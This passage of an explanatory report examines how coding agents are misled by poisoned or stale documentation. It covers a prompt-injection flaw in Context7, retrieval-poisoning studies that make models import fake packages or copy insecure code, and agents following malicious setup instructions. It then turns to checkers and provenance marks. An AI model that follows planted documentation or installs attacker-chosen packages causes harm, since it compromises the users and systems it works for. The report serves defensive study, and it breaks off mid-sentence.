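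The February flaw got an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities nearly six months later, on 18 August, as NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), which covers Context7 up to version 2.1.2. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, the advisory behind the entry, credits Noma's researcher and rates the severity as medium, at 6.4 out of 10, although Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical. Unusually, the rating lists no harm to Context7 itself but high potential harm to the systems connected to it, which makes sense because other programs act on the text Context7 supplies.

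### Planted text and honest mistakes

Accidental errors in documentation reach an agent the same way planted ones do. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined servers whose descriptions didn't match their code, including some that hid unsafe behavior. The paper avoided accusing individual maintainers because an outdated or incomplete description could have caused the same mismatch.

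An attacker would register the false package name before adding it to the documentation, so that the installation works and nobody has a reason to look for an error. Someone who gets the name wrong by accident won't have done this, and will normally correct the mistake when told.

An attacker can also choose wording meant to make a false entry rank first in a search or sound more convincing than the correct version, which someone making an honest mistake isn't trying to do. Researchers have measured how much difference this makes.

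### False code manuals

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, studied systems that retrieve example code and documentation before a model answers a programming question. Such a system converts each text into a list of numbers, E, that represents its meaning, and ranks documents by

similarity = cos(E(question), E(document))

A value near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing. In most of the experiments, the model received the ten highest-ranked documents.

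The researchers added two things to existing documents about a popular package. The first was a short string of characters, chosen to make the document more similar to questions that people were likely to ask. The second was a comment recommending a false package with a similar name, in words that models tended to accept. They tuned the string on 80% of their questions and tested on the other 20%, since a real attacker wouldn't know exactly what users will ask. They counted an attack as successful if the model's code imported the false package.

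The table shows the results for matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, with GPT-4o-mini writing the code.

| Additions to the documents | Poisoned documents in the top ten | Answers that imported the false package |
|---|---|---|
| A plain recommendation | 2.95 | 19.4% |
| The same, with an older method of raising the rank | 4.69 | 38.7% |
| Both of the researchers' additions | 7.42 | 67.7% |

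The plain recommendation is the closest of these to an honest mistake, and it misled the model in about a fifth of its answers. Better ranking alone doubled that rate, and better ranking combined with better wording more than tripled it. In the last row, about seven of the ten documents recommended the same package. The model could treat this as broad agreement, but one attacker had edited all seven. Tuning didn't always help. For SciPy, a scientific computing library, the plain recommendation worked slightly better than the full attack (29.4% against 23.5%).

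The result also depended heavily on the model. With the full attack on matplotlib, the rate was 25.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9.7% for GPT-4o and 3.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old, and current ones may do better or worse.

Package names that sounded like improvements, with "safe" or "v2" added, generally worked better than misspellings, which the models tended to correct. Even a package with "malware" in its name got into 20% to 53% of answers, depending on the model. These percentages are imprecise because that test seems to have used only about 15 questions, since all the rates are multiples of one fifteenth.

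The poisoned matplotlib documents made up 0.15% of the collection. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3, the attack began to work when 3% of the documents about matplotlib were poisoned, or about 0.01% of the whole collection. A large collection offers less protection than one might expect, because answering a question about charts only requires retrieving documents about charts. Real services may rank results in more complicated ways, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge could weaken the attack.

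### Flawed code with a reassuring comment

A poisoned document can contain insecure code without mentioning any package. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) took correct Java and C functions, put a known type of security flaw into each and added comments that falsely described the code as safe. They added 85 of these functions to a collection of 12,053 harmless ones, at most one for each programming task they expected a user to request.

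When a model received one of those tasks, the poisoned function was always among the top three results. Between 80% and 93% of attacks succeeded, depending on which of three models wrote the code. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the new code contained the type of flaw they had planted. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) used a less strict measure and found that a single poisoned example could leave about 48% of CodeLlama's code vulnerable. A general rate like this is harder to interpret because models also write plenty of vulnerable code without poisoned examples.

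Gadey and colleagues then added a defense that retrieves security advice and puts it in the prompt alongside the examples. The attack still succeeded 40% to 71% of the time. The advice evidently helped, but the model was still reading a flawed example that closely matched its task. The researchers had chosen the tasks in advance, and an attacker who guessed wrong about what people would ask for would succeed less often.

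### Filters and reputation

A filter for prompt injection looks for text meant to give the model orders. It can catch attacks like the ContextCrush demonstration, where the planted text had nothing to do with using a library. Catching a false package is much harder, because documentation normally tells readers to install things, and the instruction has the same form whether the package is real, misremembered or malicious.

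Ye and colleagues considered several filters for their own attack and didn't find a good one. Blocking comments that recommend a safer or more reliable package would also remove good advice. Blocking meaningless strings would also remove harmless ones, which are common in code. They also had DeepSeek-V3 look for signs of poisoning in the retrieved documents, the full prompt and the finished answer. This was costly, and it caught some cases but missed many.

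A narrower filter could check facts instead of tone. Shmueli suggests that Context Hub scan submissions for packages it can't verify. This scan would have caught both false guides in the test, because neither package existed, but it wouldn't catch a package that the attacker had already registered.

Source reputation makes an anonymous copy less likely to outrank the official documentation. A benchmark can't do this if the copy answers questions equally well. But Noma's researchers warn that attackers can manipulate popularity and trust scores. A rating based on age and followers also penalizes new projects with good documentation, and it offers no protection if the official source is wrong.

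According to LAP, Context Hub labelled documents as official because their contributors said they were. Shmueli proposes requiring contributors to prove cryptographically that they control the company's domain. That would establish who published a guide, but not whether anyone had tested it. LAP compiles official specifications instead of relying on volunteers. This removes an attacker's easiest way in, but a specification can also be out of date, and it is less likely to mention the workarounds that users discover.

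Avoiding these services isn't obviously safer, because an agent without one may search the open web, where nobody reviews the content. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* found that 2.54% of the llms.txt files it examined came from parked domains advertising themselves to agents, and that a small number contained instructions aimed at the model reading them.

### Limits on what agents may install

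Another approach is to accept that some false documents will get through and restrict what an agent can do after reading one. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested how much protection agents provide on their own. They altered the setup documentation of small Python projects in twelve ways and asked agents to install everything. The false instructions were in the projects' own files rather than a documentation service, but the agents faced a similar decision.

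The result depended on the agent program as well as the model, so testing a model in one program gives little information about its behavior in another. One set of instructions sent the agent to an untrusted package server on the local machine. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the problem in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the untrusted server was on the internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code but all 10 in Copilot CLI.

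All nine combinations of program and model refused a suspicious installation when a program's error message suggested it, but many followed equally bad instructions in a README or a list of dependencies. Both kinds of text reach the model as tool output, so their rank in the instruction hierarchy can't explain the difference. The agents seem to trust text that looks like documentation. If so, they may also trust poisoned entries in a documentation service, where every entry looks like documentation.

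Warnings in the prompt helped only with the danger they described. Advice to examine names and sources raised detection of a hidden package server from 0% to as much as 93% across three OpenAI models, but did not help with outdated packages that had known security holes. When the prompt specifically mentioned those holes, Sonnet's refusals rose from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10.

Bagmar and Saraf recommend an ordinary program that checks each package's name, source and version before installation, and report that it closes most of the gap. A company can be stricter and allow only packages on an approved list, but agents would then rely even more on packages that are already popular. When Ye and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 pick a machine-learning package 100 times, it chose the same one every time.

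A list of approved packages would have stopped anyone from installing Shmueli's false packages, but it wouldn't have kept them out of CLAUDE.md. To guard against that, a team could require a person to approve any change to its context files. The list also wouldn't have helped against ContextCrush, because the agent needed only its existing access to files and the network. Keeping passwords and keys where the agent can't read them would have prevented some of that damage.

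None of these limits would stop the flawed functions in *CodePoisonRAG*, because copying one involves no new package or suspicious command. Each function is ordinary code under a comment that describes it as safe. Somebody has to compare the comment with the code to catch the problem.

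## Systems that check documentation against code

Comparing a description with its code is slow. For *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) needed 5 to 15 minutes to decide whether a function contradicted its documentation, even with a tool highlighting the suspected mismatch. At that rate, 1,000 functions would take 83 to 250 hours. Several systems try to reduce this work, and they differ mainly in what they compare.

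### Change alerts

The cheapest method doesn't read the description at all. It only checks whether the code changed while its description stayed the same.

Vasilopoulos built a detector like this for the game project described earlier, where outdated specifications were the main documentation failure. At least twice, an outdated document led an agent to write code that conflicted with a recent refactoring. In one case, the combat specification sent damage calculations down a deprecated path; the paper gives no details of the other. Vasilopoulos caught both in the same session, but had to diagnose them by hand.

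The detector is a small Python program that runs at the start of each session. The project's retrieval service already has a list of which source files belong to which part of the game. The program reads the recent Git commits, looks up each changed file in that list, and checks whether the matching specification changed too. If it didn't, the program adds a warning to the text the agent reads.

Vasilopoulos didn't measure how many outdated documents the detector finds, but its design leaves some gaps. It can't catch a description that was false from the start or warn about a file that isn't on the list. Any edit to the specification would probably also stop its warning, even if the outdated line stays in place, as with the 19 edits that missed the three stale lines in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. Many code changes need no new documentation, so many warnings will be unnecessary. Even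 with the detector, Vasilopoulos spent one to two hours a week on maintenance, including a review of every document every two weeks.

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn found that a file was more likely to receive a later fix when agents had changed it without changing its documentation than when they had changed both. The researchers recommend treating changes that leave out the documentation as a sign of risk.

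A more elaborate system, *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026), uses code changes only to decide where to look. It filters a project's commits for ones that might affect the README, compares the README with the code and with outside facts such as the packages the project depends on, and then has a separate judge discard false alarms. The paper reports 66 errors, of which developers have confirmed 44 and fixed 26. Homemade checks can be much less reliable. A developer interviewed for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) had a command for verifying specifications that worked about half the time.

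### Retrieved evidence

A comment can seem correct when read with its function but be wrong because of code in another file. *Context-as-AI-Service* (Gawde, Repantis and colleagues at Meta, 2026) gives the example of a method documented as removing an object. The method passes the job to another part of the program, which removes the object only in the next processing cycle. A programmer who trusts the comment may write code that assumes the object is already gone.

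The CAIS system indexes the source code, tests, examples and outside documentation. An agent can then search by behavior as well as by name, with a query such as "deferred removal semantics". CAIS combines keyword search with search by meaning and returns short passages with their sources. The agent can then open the full files if needed.

The team tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a company software kit of about 200 source files. In the first test, the agent reviewed the comments in a 900-line file. With ordinary file-reading and search tools, it added five missing comments and flagged no existing comment as wrong. With CAIS, it added the same five and found four more problems, including the removal comment and a comment that described an argument as the wrong kind of identifier.

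The second test used a model-written tutorial that had already passed a five-stage process, in which a validator confirmed 17 claims about the software. The agent with CAIS then found that one file address was wrong, so the tutorial's code would fail. The validator had accepted the address because its format was valid. Only examples elsewhere showed that the prefix already included the folder that the tutorial added again. The agent also found two missing prerequisites and a needlessly long piece of code.

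CAIS also saved time, 22% in the first test and 34% in the second, averaged over five runs. But the evidence comes from two tasks in one private codebase. The researchers kept only findings that the ordinary agent had missed and a person had confirmed, so the eight findings can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate or how many errors both agents missed.

More evidence also helps only if it is independent. A search for evidence on the docstring's claim that the refund function "drops fractions by design" would return the code and the test, which share the docstring's mistake.

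### The round trip

Another way to test a description is to have a model rebuild the code from the description alone, then compare the result with the original. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt code should behave differently.

Documentary, the system in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, checks the docstrings of single Python functions against their code. A model gets the function's docstring and the rest of the file, and writes the missing code. The same model then judges whether the new code is equivalent to the original. If it isn't, the model lists the differences and rewrites the docstring to cover them. This repeats up to five times.

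The researchers tested it on 238 functions from 12 projects, using the projects' own tests to check the rebuilt code. Documentary produced a docstring good enough to rebuild the function in 53.4% of cases, compared with 34.0% when the same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, wrote a docstring in one attempt. An attempt cost about a cent. But when Documentary declared a docstring equivalent, the tests agreed only 66.4% of the time. (Another passage in the paper gives 88.9% and doesn't explain the difference.)

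Part of the problem may be that one model does every job. Suppose the docstring for `refund_cents` reads only "Returns the refund in cents." It doesn't mention rounding, but a model that habitually writes `//` for whole-number amounts will write it again, so the rebuilt function will match the original and the docstring will pass. A different model, or a person, might round. The judge can also miss the kinds of difference that the writer tends to overlook.

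Having a second model rebuild the code tests whether a docstring relies on one model's habits. When the researchers gave the accepted docstrings to GPT-5 nano, 89.6% of its functions passed, and 74.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's did. Most of the docstrings therefore didn't rely on one model's habits, though some may have. *AfterVibe* (2026) uses a fresh model instance that has seen neither the code nor the original conversation, so it can't copy from them, but a fresh instance of the same model still has the same habits.

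A false statement can also pass the check because it doesn't change the rebuilt code. In one of the paper's examples, a function reads a list of the websites allowed to call a service from a browser, and uses an empty list if the setting is missing. Documentary's docstring reads, in part, "defaults to an empty tuple, allowing all origins". Nothing in the function supports the last three words, and an empty list of allowed sites would normally allow none. But a model given the docstring still writes the empty list, so the rebuilt code matches and the docstring passes. Documentary has a step for removing unsupported statements, but it runs only when the ordinary attempts have failed.

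Even a perfect round trip would preserve bugs. The docstring "Drops fractions by design" passes because theரebuilt function uses `//` again. The other docstring, "rounded to the nearest cent", fails because the function rebuilt from it returns 667. Documentary's prompt calls the existing code "the correct implementation", so the model would then rewrite the docstring to match the code, removing the only written record of what the shop's owner wanted. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its round trip tests whether the specification captures what the code does, so the rebuilt code doesn't have to fix existing defects.

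The same techniques can report a disagreement instead of removing it. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write tests from the documentation, then runs them on the existing code. A failure might mean that the test is bad, so the model also writes a new version of the function from the documentation. CASCADE reports a problem only if the existing code fails a test that the new code passes. For the first refund docstring, the existing code would return 666 and the new code 667, so CASCADE would send the owner a report. In real projects, it found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies, and developers have fixed 10 of them. CASCADE misses some errors because it is built to avoid false alarms, and it would accept the "by design" docstring.

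### Direct comparison by a model

The simplest approach is to ask a model whether a function and its documentation disagree, but models tend to flag nearly every function. When Xu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects, it flagged at least 90% of them, and GPT-4.1 did little better. Many of the flags were for details the documentation left out, which is normal because documentation is supposed to be shorter than code.

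Telling the model to ignore omissions hardly helped, so DocPrism has the model report them separately. The model fills in a form, first summarizing the documentation and the code, then answering three questions: whether the documentation describes something the code doesn't do, whether the two conflict, and whether the code does something the documentation leaves out. An ordinary program then deletes the answers to the third question.

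With the form, the share of flagged functions fell to 17%. People checked all the flags and found that 211 of the 337 flagged functions (63%) had a real error in either the code or the documentation. Those 211 are 11% of all the functions, whose documentation the paper treats as written by developers. The true share of functions with errors is probably higher, because nobody checked the ones that DocPrism did not flag.

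A separate set of 52 functions had complete labels. The paper lists DocPrism's recall on this set as 0.71, but the other scores it reports are possible only if DocPrism found five of the six faulty functions, a recall of 0.83. With only six errors, the difference is a single function, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many errors the tool misses.

About a third of the false complaints arose because the model had no information about what another function did. Missing information can also hide errors. In Kiecker and colleagues' main example, the documentation for a text-matching function said it ignored capitalization. It didn't, but the comparison happened several calls deeper, and GPT-4.1 mini usually reported no problem. Retrieval like CAIS's might help, and so might running the function.

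Test results can also overstate how accurate these tools are on real projects. On a standard test set that pairs old comments with newer code, 83% of the flags from an earlier checker, C4RLLaMA, were correct. On functions as they appear in real projects, it flagged every one, and 8% of those flags were correct. DocPrism's accuracy fell less, from 78% to 58%.

These are older models, and newer ones seem to raise fewer false alarms but still miss a lot. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models audited a personal repository that agents edited every day. The repository had 47 known outdated statements, and Aliabadi planted 20 more errors. At least 93% of the findings in each run were correct. But the best model, Sonnet, found only half of the real outdated statements per run, and three runs together found 64%. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements.

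The planted errors were easier to find, so a test using only planted errors would have overstated how well the audits work. The audits caught 80% of the planted dead paths but only 33% of the false descriptions of what a script did. Even the 50% figure may be too high, since an earlier model audit had already found 22 of the 47 statements.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

A checker can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Take 1,000 claims, of which 22 are false, which is the error rate that Ghimire and Damian estimated for paths in context files. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. (These two rates are invented, but 5% isn't unusually bad. DocPrism wrongly flagged at least 7% of the functions that had no error.)

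| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 17.6 | 4.4 | 22 |
| True claims | 48.9 | 929.1 | 978 |
| Total | 66.5 | 933.5 | 1,000 |

The checker raises about 67 alarms, and the share that are right is

17.6 / 66.5 ≈ 26%

Nearly three out of four alarms are wrong because true claims far outnumber false ones, which gives the checker many more chances to raise a false alarm. If 110 of the 1,000 claims were false, roughly the rate that Xu and colleagues found for functions, about 66% of the same checker's alarms would be right. A tool tested on bad documentation will therefore have a smaller share of correct alarms when a team runs it on good documentation. Aliabadi's 93% likewise looks better than it would have without the 20 planted errors, which gave the models more real errors to flag.

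A second check can help a lot, which is why READU and CASCADE include extra steps. If the second check dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct ones, about 21 alarms would remain, 76% of them correct. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is doubtful when the same model does both.

Letting an agent act on every alarm could also make the documentation less accurate. If it "corrected" all 67 flagged claims, it would fix about 18 false ones. Assuming each unnecessary correction made a true claim false, it would also add about 49 false claims, raising the total from 22 to about 53.

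### Who approves the changes

*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that maintains the documentation of an A/B testing service, which customers use to compare two versions of a product. The system looks for errors in the documentation mainly by examining customers' questions rather than the code, and a person approves each change.

When a support ticket arrives, an agent drafts an answer using only the documentation, and the engineer on duty resolves the ticket. A second agent compares the two answers and records anything the documentation lacked. In one case, a customer's analysis job had vanished. The first agent offered plausible explanations from the documentation, but the engineer knew that a maintenance patch had restarted the machine and that the restarted job had hit an undocumented time limit. Another agent researches each gap, drafts a correction, puts it through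 an automated review and submits it as a proposed change. A person must approve the change before it enters the documentation, because a wrong correction would become the official answer for every later reader and agent.

In a 43-day trial, the system handled 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. More than 90% of these were missing information rather than outdated statements. For 35 repaired gaps, the agent answered the original ticket again, and a panel of models preferred the new answer 71.4% of the time. Masoero repeated the comparison without knowing which answer was newer and got a similar result. The test reused the tickets that had exposed the gaps, though, so it doesn't show whether the repairs help with new questions.

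The system also had a change alert that monitored 18 code packages, looked up which of 21 documents each change might affect, and used a model to assess whether the document was now out of date. It recorded no gaps during the trial. There may have been few to find, but the alert can't detect changes in code that nobody has linked to a document.

Tickets also miss some false statements, because a customer who believes one has no reason to ask about it, and neither does that customer's agent.

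It is also unclear whether the arrangement saves work. The agent drafts a correction in under five minutes, but Masoero didn't measure how long people spent reviewing the drafts. The tracker lists all 92 gaps as fixed, most of them in one batch at the end of the trial. If reviewers have to approve dozens of plausible corrections at once, they may not read each one carefully.

### What a program can test and what needs a person

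A program can check some claims without a model. It can confirm that a path exists, run an installation command in an isolated environment, or run a code example and compare the output. It has to check the right result, because the stale test command in the previous experiment reported success without running any tests.

Aliabadi gives a small example from a repository whose documentation stated how many skill files it had. In all three runs without a check, the agent added a new skill file but left an old count somewhere. When a program counted the files and blocked commits with a wrong count, the agent corrected every number in both runs that did the task. Such checks are narrow, and each time Aliabadi added one, a different kind of outdated statement turned up within nine days.

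Claims about how code behaves can be tested if they are specific enough. A single run can disprove "rounds to the nearest cent", but "handles refunds correctly" cannot be tested until somebody defines "correctly".

Running the code can't settle claims about what people want, such as the words "by design" in the refund docstring or the claim that Codebook supports VS Code. A maintainer could confirm or deny either in seconds if asked.

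Yuan and colleagues built a system that translates generated code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules so that a model can't gloss over awkward details. A model then compares the English with the user's original request, marks the lines that may not match, and asks the user about each one. In their study of bugs, people could recognize 82% to 83% of the errors from the English version alone. Across their benchmarks, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from a range of 28.7–73.2% to a range of 65.4–93.5%.

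For the mug shop, the question might be whether a customer who returns one of three mugs bought for $20 should get back 666 or 667 cents. The owner can answer this without reading any code. But unless the answer is saved with the function, along with a record of who gave it, the next model will have to guess again.

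## Marking who wrote a document and what it was checked against

A provenance mark could record the shop owner's answer about rounding so that later agents can read it. Most existing marks instead record whether an AI system helped write the text.

A reader might also want to know which version of the code a description refers to, and who or what checked it. Knowing who wrote the description doesn't answer either question. For example, a person may have written "rounded to the nearest cent" about code that has changed twice since, while a model may have written "drops fractions" an hour ago, after running the function but without asking anyone whether the owner wanted fractions dropped.

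### A record for one paragraph

Suppose the shop's documentation contains this paragraph:

> `refund_cents` drops fractions of a cent. A customer who returns one of three mugs bought for $20 gets 666 cents. The owner wants refunds rounded to the nearest cent, which would be 667.

An invented record for it could look like this:

```yaml
paragraph: docs/refunds.md, "Rounding"
written_by: example-model-2
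written_on: 2026-11-02
commit: 4e1a9c7
files_read: [src/refunds.py, tests/test_refunds.py]
checks_run:
  - refund_cents(2000, 3, 1) returned 666
reviewed_by: shop owner
reviewed_on: 2026-11-03
review_covered: intended rounding only
```

The commit identifies the saved version of the project that the model read. The check supports the first two sentences of the paragraph, and the owner's review supports the third. The owner may never have looked at the code, so without the last line, a later agent could take the review as approval of the whole paragraph.

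Records like this would also have exposed the problem with the earlier docstring and test, which seemed to confirm each other. Both records would list `src/refunds.py` as the only source, and neither would name anyone who had approved the words "by design".

The agent software should list the files and checks, since it logs what the agent opened and ran. If the model lists them from memory, the record has the same risk of unfaithful claims as any other work report. The owner's approval should come from the owner's own account.

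### Finding out whether the code has changed

Before relying on the paragraph, an agent can run this command:

```
git diff --name-only 4e1a9c7 -- src/refunds.py tests/test_refunds.py
```

Git prints the name of each listed file that differs from the version in commit 4e1a9c7. If it prints nothing, no change to those files has made the paragraph out of date, although the paragraph could still have been wrong from the start. If it prints `src/refunds.py`, the agent should reread the function or repeat the check. If somebody has fixed the rounding, for example, the check now returns 667 and the paragraph's first two sentences are out of date, but the owner's preference still stands.

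Unlike Vasilopoulos's change detector, this comparison keeps reporting the difference until someone updates the commit in the record. But an agent that updates the commit without rereading the code will hide the problem.

The comparison also misses changes in files the model didn't read. If the checkout program starts rounding refunds itself, customers will get a different amount even though both listed files stay the same. Nor can the comparison detect changes outside the repository, such as the publication of Codebook's VS Code extension.

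Listing more files reduces the first of these gaps but causes more false alarms. If each file has a 10% chance of changing in a month (an invented rate) and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* files has changed is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 19% for two files and 65% for ten, and many of the changes won't affect the paragraph.

If someone copies the documentation into another project, commit 4e1a9c7 won't exist there and Git will return an error. The same happens in a download that contains only the latest commit, even if the paragraph is up to date. Storing a hash of each file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) would allow the comparison without the old commit.

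### Lines in commit messages

The simplest marks are trailers, which are lines at the end of a commit message. `Co-authored-by: Claude` is a common one. It applies to the whole commit, so if a model wrote a docstring and a person wrote the code, the trailer doesn't show who wrote which.

An agent can trace a sentence in a README to its commit trailer with Git's blame command, which shows the commit that last changed each line. This only helps if the agent runs the command, and if a later commit only reformats the line, blame will show that commit instead of the original.

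A fork includes the project's history, so the forks that spread the react-codeshift command would have kept any trailer on the original commit. The pasted copies would have lost it, because pasting copies only the text.

### What the Linux kernel tried

The developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced a standard trailer for AI-assisted work in 2026 and removed the requirement later that year. The original version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asked contributors to give the agent, the model version and any specialized analysis tools, as in this example:

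```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Coccinelle and sparse are programs that analyse code, so the trailer contained a little information about tools as well as authorship.

In July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, posted the patch for discussion. It describes the names as free advertising that adds little useful information. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before applying patches. The Linux kernel documentation used the shorter form by September.

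Without the model's name, maintainers who learn that one version misdescribes a certain kind of code can't search the history for everything that version wrote.

In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the model had done:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

This is more useful to a reviewer than a model's name. If the same model wrote the code and the tests, as in the mug shop, passing tests are less reassuring.

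Other developers wanted to drop the trailer. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), Jeff Layton argued that the data was flawed because not everyone followed the rule, and that the purpose of collecting it was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, replied that the trailer was already useful for many patches. Another participant didn't care about statistics but wanted a signal for how to review a patch. A developer in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) also pointed out that contributors could deny using a model and nobody could prove otherwise.

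By October, Kroah-Hartman supported removing the trailer, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). About 10% of the 18,533 commits examined for Linux 7.3 included it, but developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. On 15 October, Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the requirement had ended. Linuxiac noted a day later that the change hadn't been merged yet. By early November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer included the section on attribution.

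The Linux kernel's rules no longer require a standard mark of AI authorship, but several related rules remain. An AI system may not add a `Signed-off-by` line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the work. The person submitting the work must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that looks for bugs must note the commit it examined, try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, and state explicitly if it couldn't build or test its fix. For someone deciding whether to trust a patch, the version examined and the checks performed are probably more useful to know than whether an AI wrote it.

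The Linux kernel's separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still request disclosure of AI use, and the *Documentation* commit that introduced them describes them as a clarification of long-standing expectations. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, quotes a report by the news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. They prefer to have this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

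A cover letter has room for more detail than a trailer, and the reviewer reads it while reviewing the change. But Git doesn't normally store it with the commits, so an agent that runs `git blame` a year later won't see it. The blog similarly complains that when a defect turns up, it will be hard to tell whether it came from generated code.

The post also quotes a description of how Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, ends each AI session with a cleanup pass of a couple of hours, which includes making sure that the code matches the comments. Anyone who later relies on those comments would benefit from knowing about that check, but the old trailer had no place to record it.

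### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format published in January, is a more detailed proposal. It records which lines of a file came from a person, an AI system or both, and can include the model's name and a link to the conversation. To find out who wrote a line, a program uses blame to find the commit that last changed it, opens the trace for that commit and file, and looks for the range that contains the line. Unlike a commit trailer, this can distinguish a model's docstring from a person's code in the same commit.

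A trace can also include a hash of the attributed text. The hash will still match if somebody moves the docstring to another file, but not if they change even one word of it.

The draft doesn't specify where a tool should store the trace, and whether the trace is copied with the repository depends on that location. Files inside the repository are included in every copy. The draft also mentions Git notes, which are comments attached to commits, but Git doesn't download them by default.

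All the examples in the draft are source files, but a tool could record a README in the same way. The draft has no standard fields for the files the model read, the checks it ran or the reviewer, and it explicitly excludes judging the quality of a contribution. A vendor could add the fields from the refund record as custom metadata, but other vendors' tools couldn't interpret them. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, a developer suggested using Agent Trace for code and linking it to a separate record for specifications and generated documents.

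The format is still at an early stage. Its schema requires a two-part version number, such as 1.0, but the examples use 0.1.0, so a strict checker would reject the draft's own "minimal valid" record. Thoughtworks rated the format "Assess" in April and reported early interest from teams (*Agent Trace*, 2026).

### The EU's marking duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible, so that others can detect that it is artificial. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The Act also provides for codes of practice on how to do the marking.

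Separately, people and organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A generated README is text, so the first duty seems to cover it. The second rarely will, because a README's subject, such as how to install a spell checker, isn't usually a matter of public interest. Neither duty requires a record of which code the text describes.

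How well a mark survives copying depends on the method. Metadata attached to a file is lost when someone copies only the words. A statistical pattern in the choice of words can survive, but a one-line docstring is too short to contain a reliable one.

| Scheme | What it records | Level of detail | Survives copying? | Status | Covers documentation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Co-authored-by` | The agent's name | Whole commit | In forks, but not when pasted | In use, optional | Yes, if it is in the commit |
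| Kernel's `Assisted-by` | AI use, and at first the model | Whole commit | In forks, but not when pasted | Requirement gone by November 2026 | Yes, if submitted as a patch |
| Agent Trace | Human, AI or mixed authorship | Range of lines | Depends on storage | Draft, January 2026 | Possible, but the draft focuses on code |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That the text is artificial | Each output | Depends on the method | Law, adopted in 2024 | Apparently, if generated |

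### What unmarked work does to the statistics

Researchers rely on these marks to count agents' work. Ghimire and Damian classified a commit as agent-assisted if they found a trace of an agent in its message, its author's account or the related pull request. Zarzycki also looked for signs in the text.

Unmarked AI-assisted work is counted in the comparison group, so the total for AI-assisted work is too low. If 40% of the Linux 7.3 commits were AI-assisted, for example, the 10% with a trailer would be only a quarter of them.

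Missing marks can also hide differences between agents and people. In Ghimire and Damian's data, 0.29% of marked commits broke a dependency rule, compared with 0.16% of the others. Suppose 30% of the others were really agents' work, and that those commits broke rules at the same rate as the marked ones. The rate for commits without an agent would then be

(0.16 − 0.3 × 0.29) / 0.7 ≈ 0.10%

Agent-assisted commits would break rules nearly three times as often as commits without an agent, rather than about 1.8 times as often. Violations were so rare that neither ratio is reliable, but the same problem affects larger studies.

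The bias can also go the other way. Developers who follow disclosure rules may be more careful than those who don't, which would make marked work look better than AI-assisted work as a whole.

### Valid marks on bad content

A mark can be genuine even if the content is harmful. npm lets publishers attach provenance to a package, which is a signed statement of the repository and automated build that produced it. According to a security notice on Socket's *@8gnc/skills* page, attackers published ten malicious versions of another package, OpenAPI React Query Codegen, all with valid provenance. An attacker who takes over a project's build process can get a genuine statement for a malicious package.

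The marks described earlier are easy to fake, since anyone can type `Co-authored-by: Claude` in a commit message or "reviewed by: shop owner" in a record. A digital signature would show that the holder of a particular key approved the exact text, but it can't stop someone deleting both the signature and the record. A reader will notice the deletion only if every document in the project is supposed to have a record.

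A computer's hardware can also authenticate the record of what an agent did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes an open specification for this, unrelated to Agent Trace. This could make it harder to invent a test run, but it wouldn't show that the test was any good. For example, Sonnet really did run the stale pyflow test command, even though the run tested nothing.

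The label "written by AI" has another weakness, which gets worse as models write more of the documentation. Suppose 4% of statements by models and 2% of statements by people are false, and models write 90% of the total. (These figures are invented.) The overall error rate is

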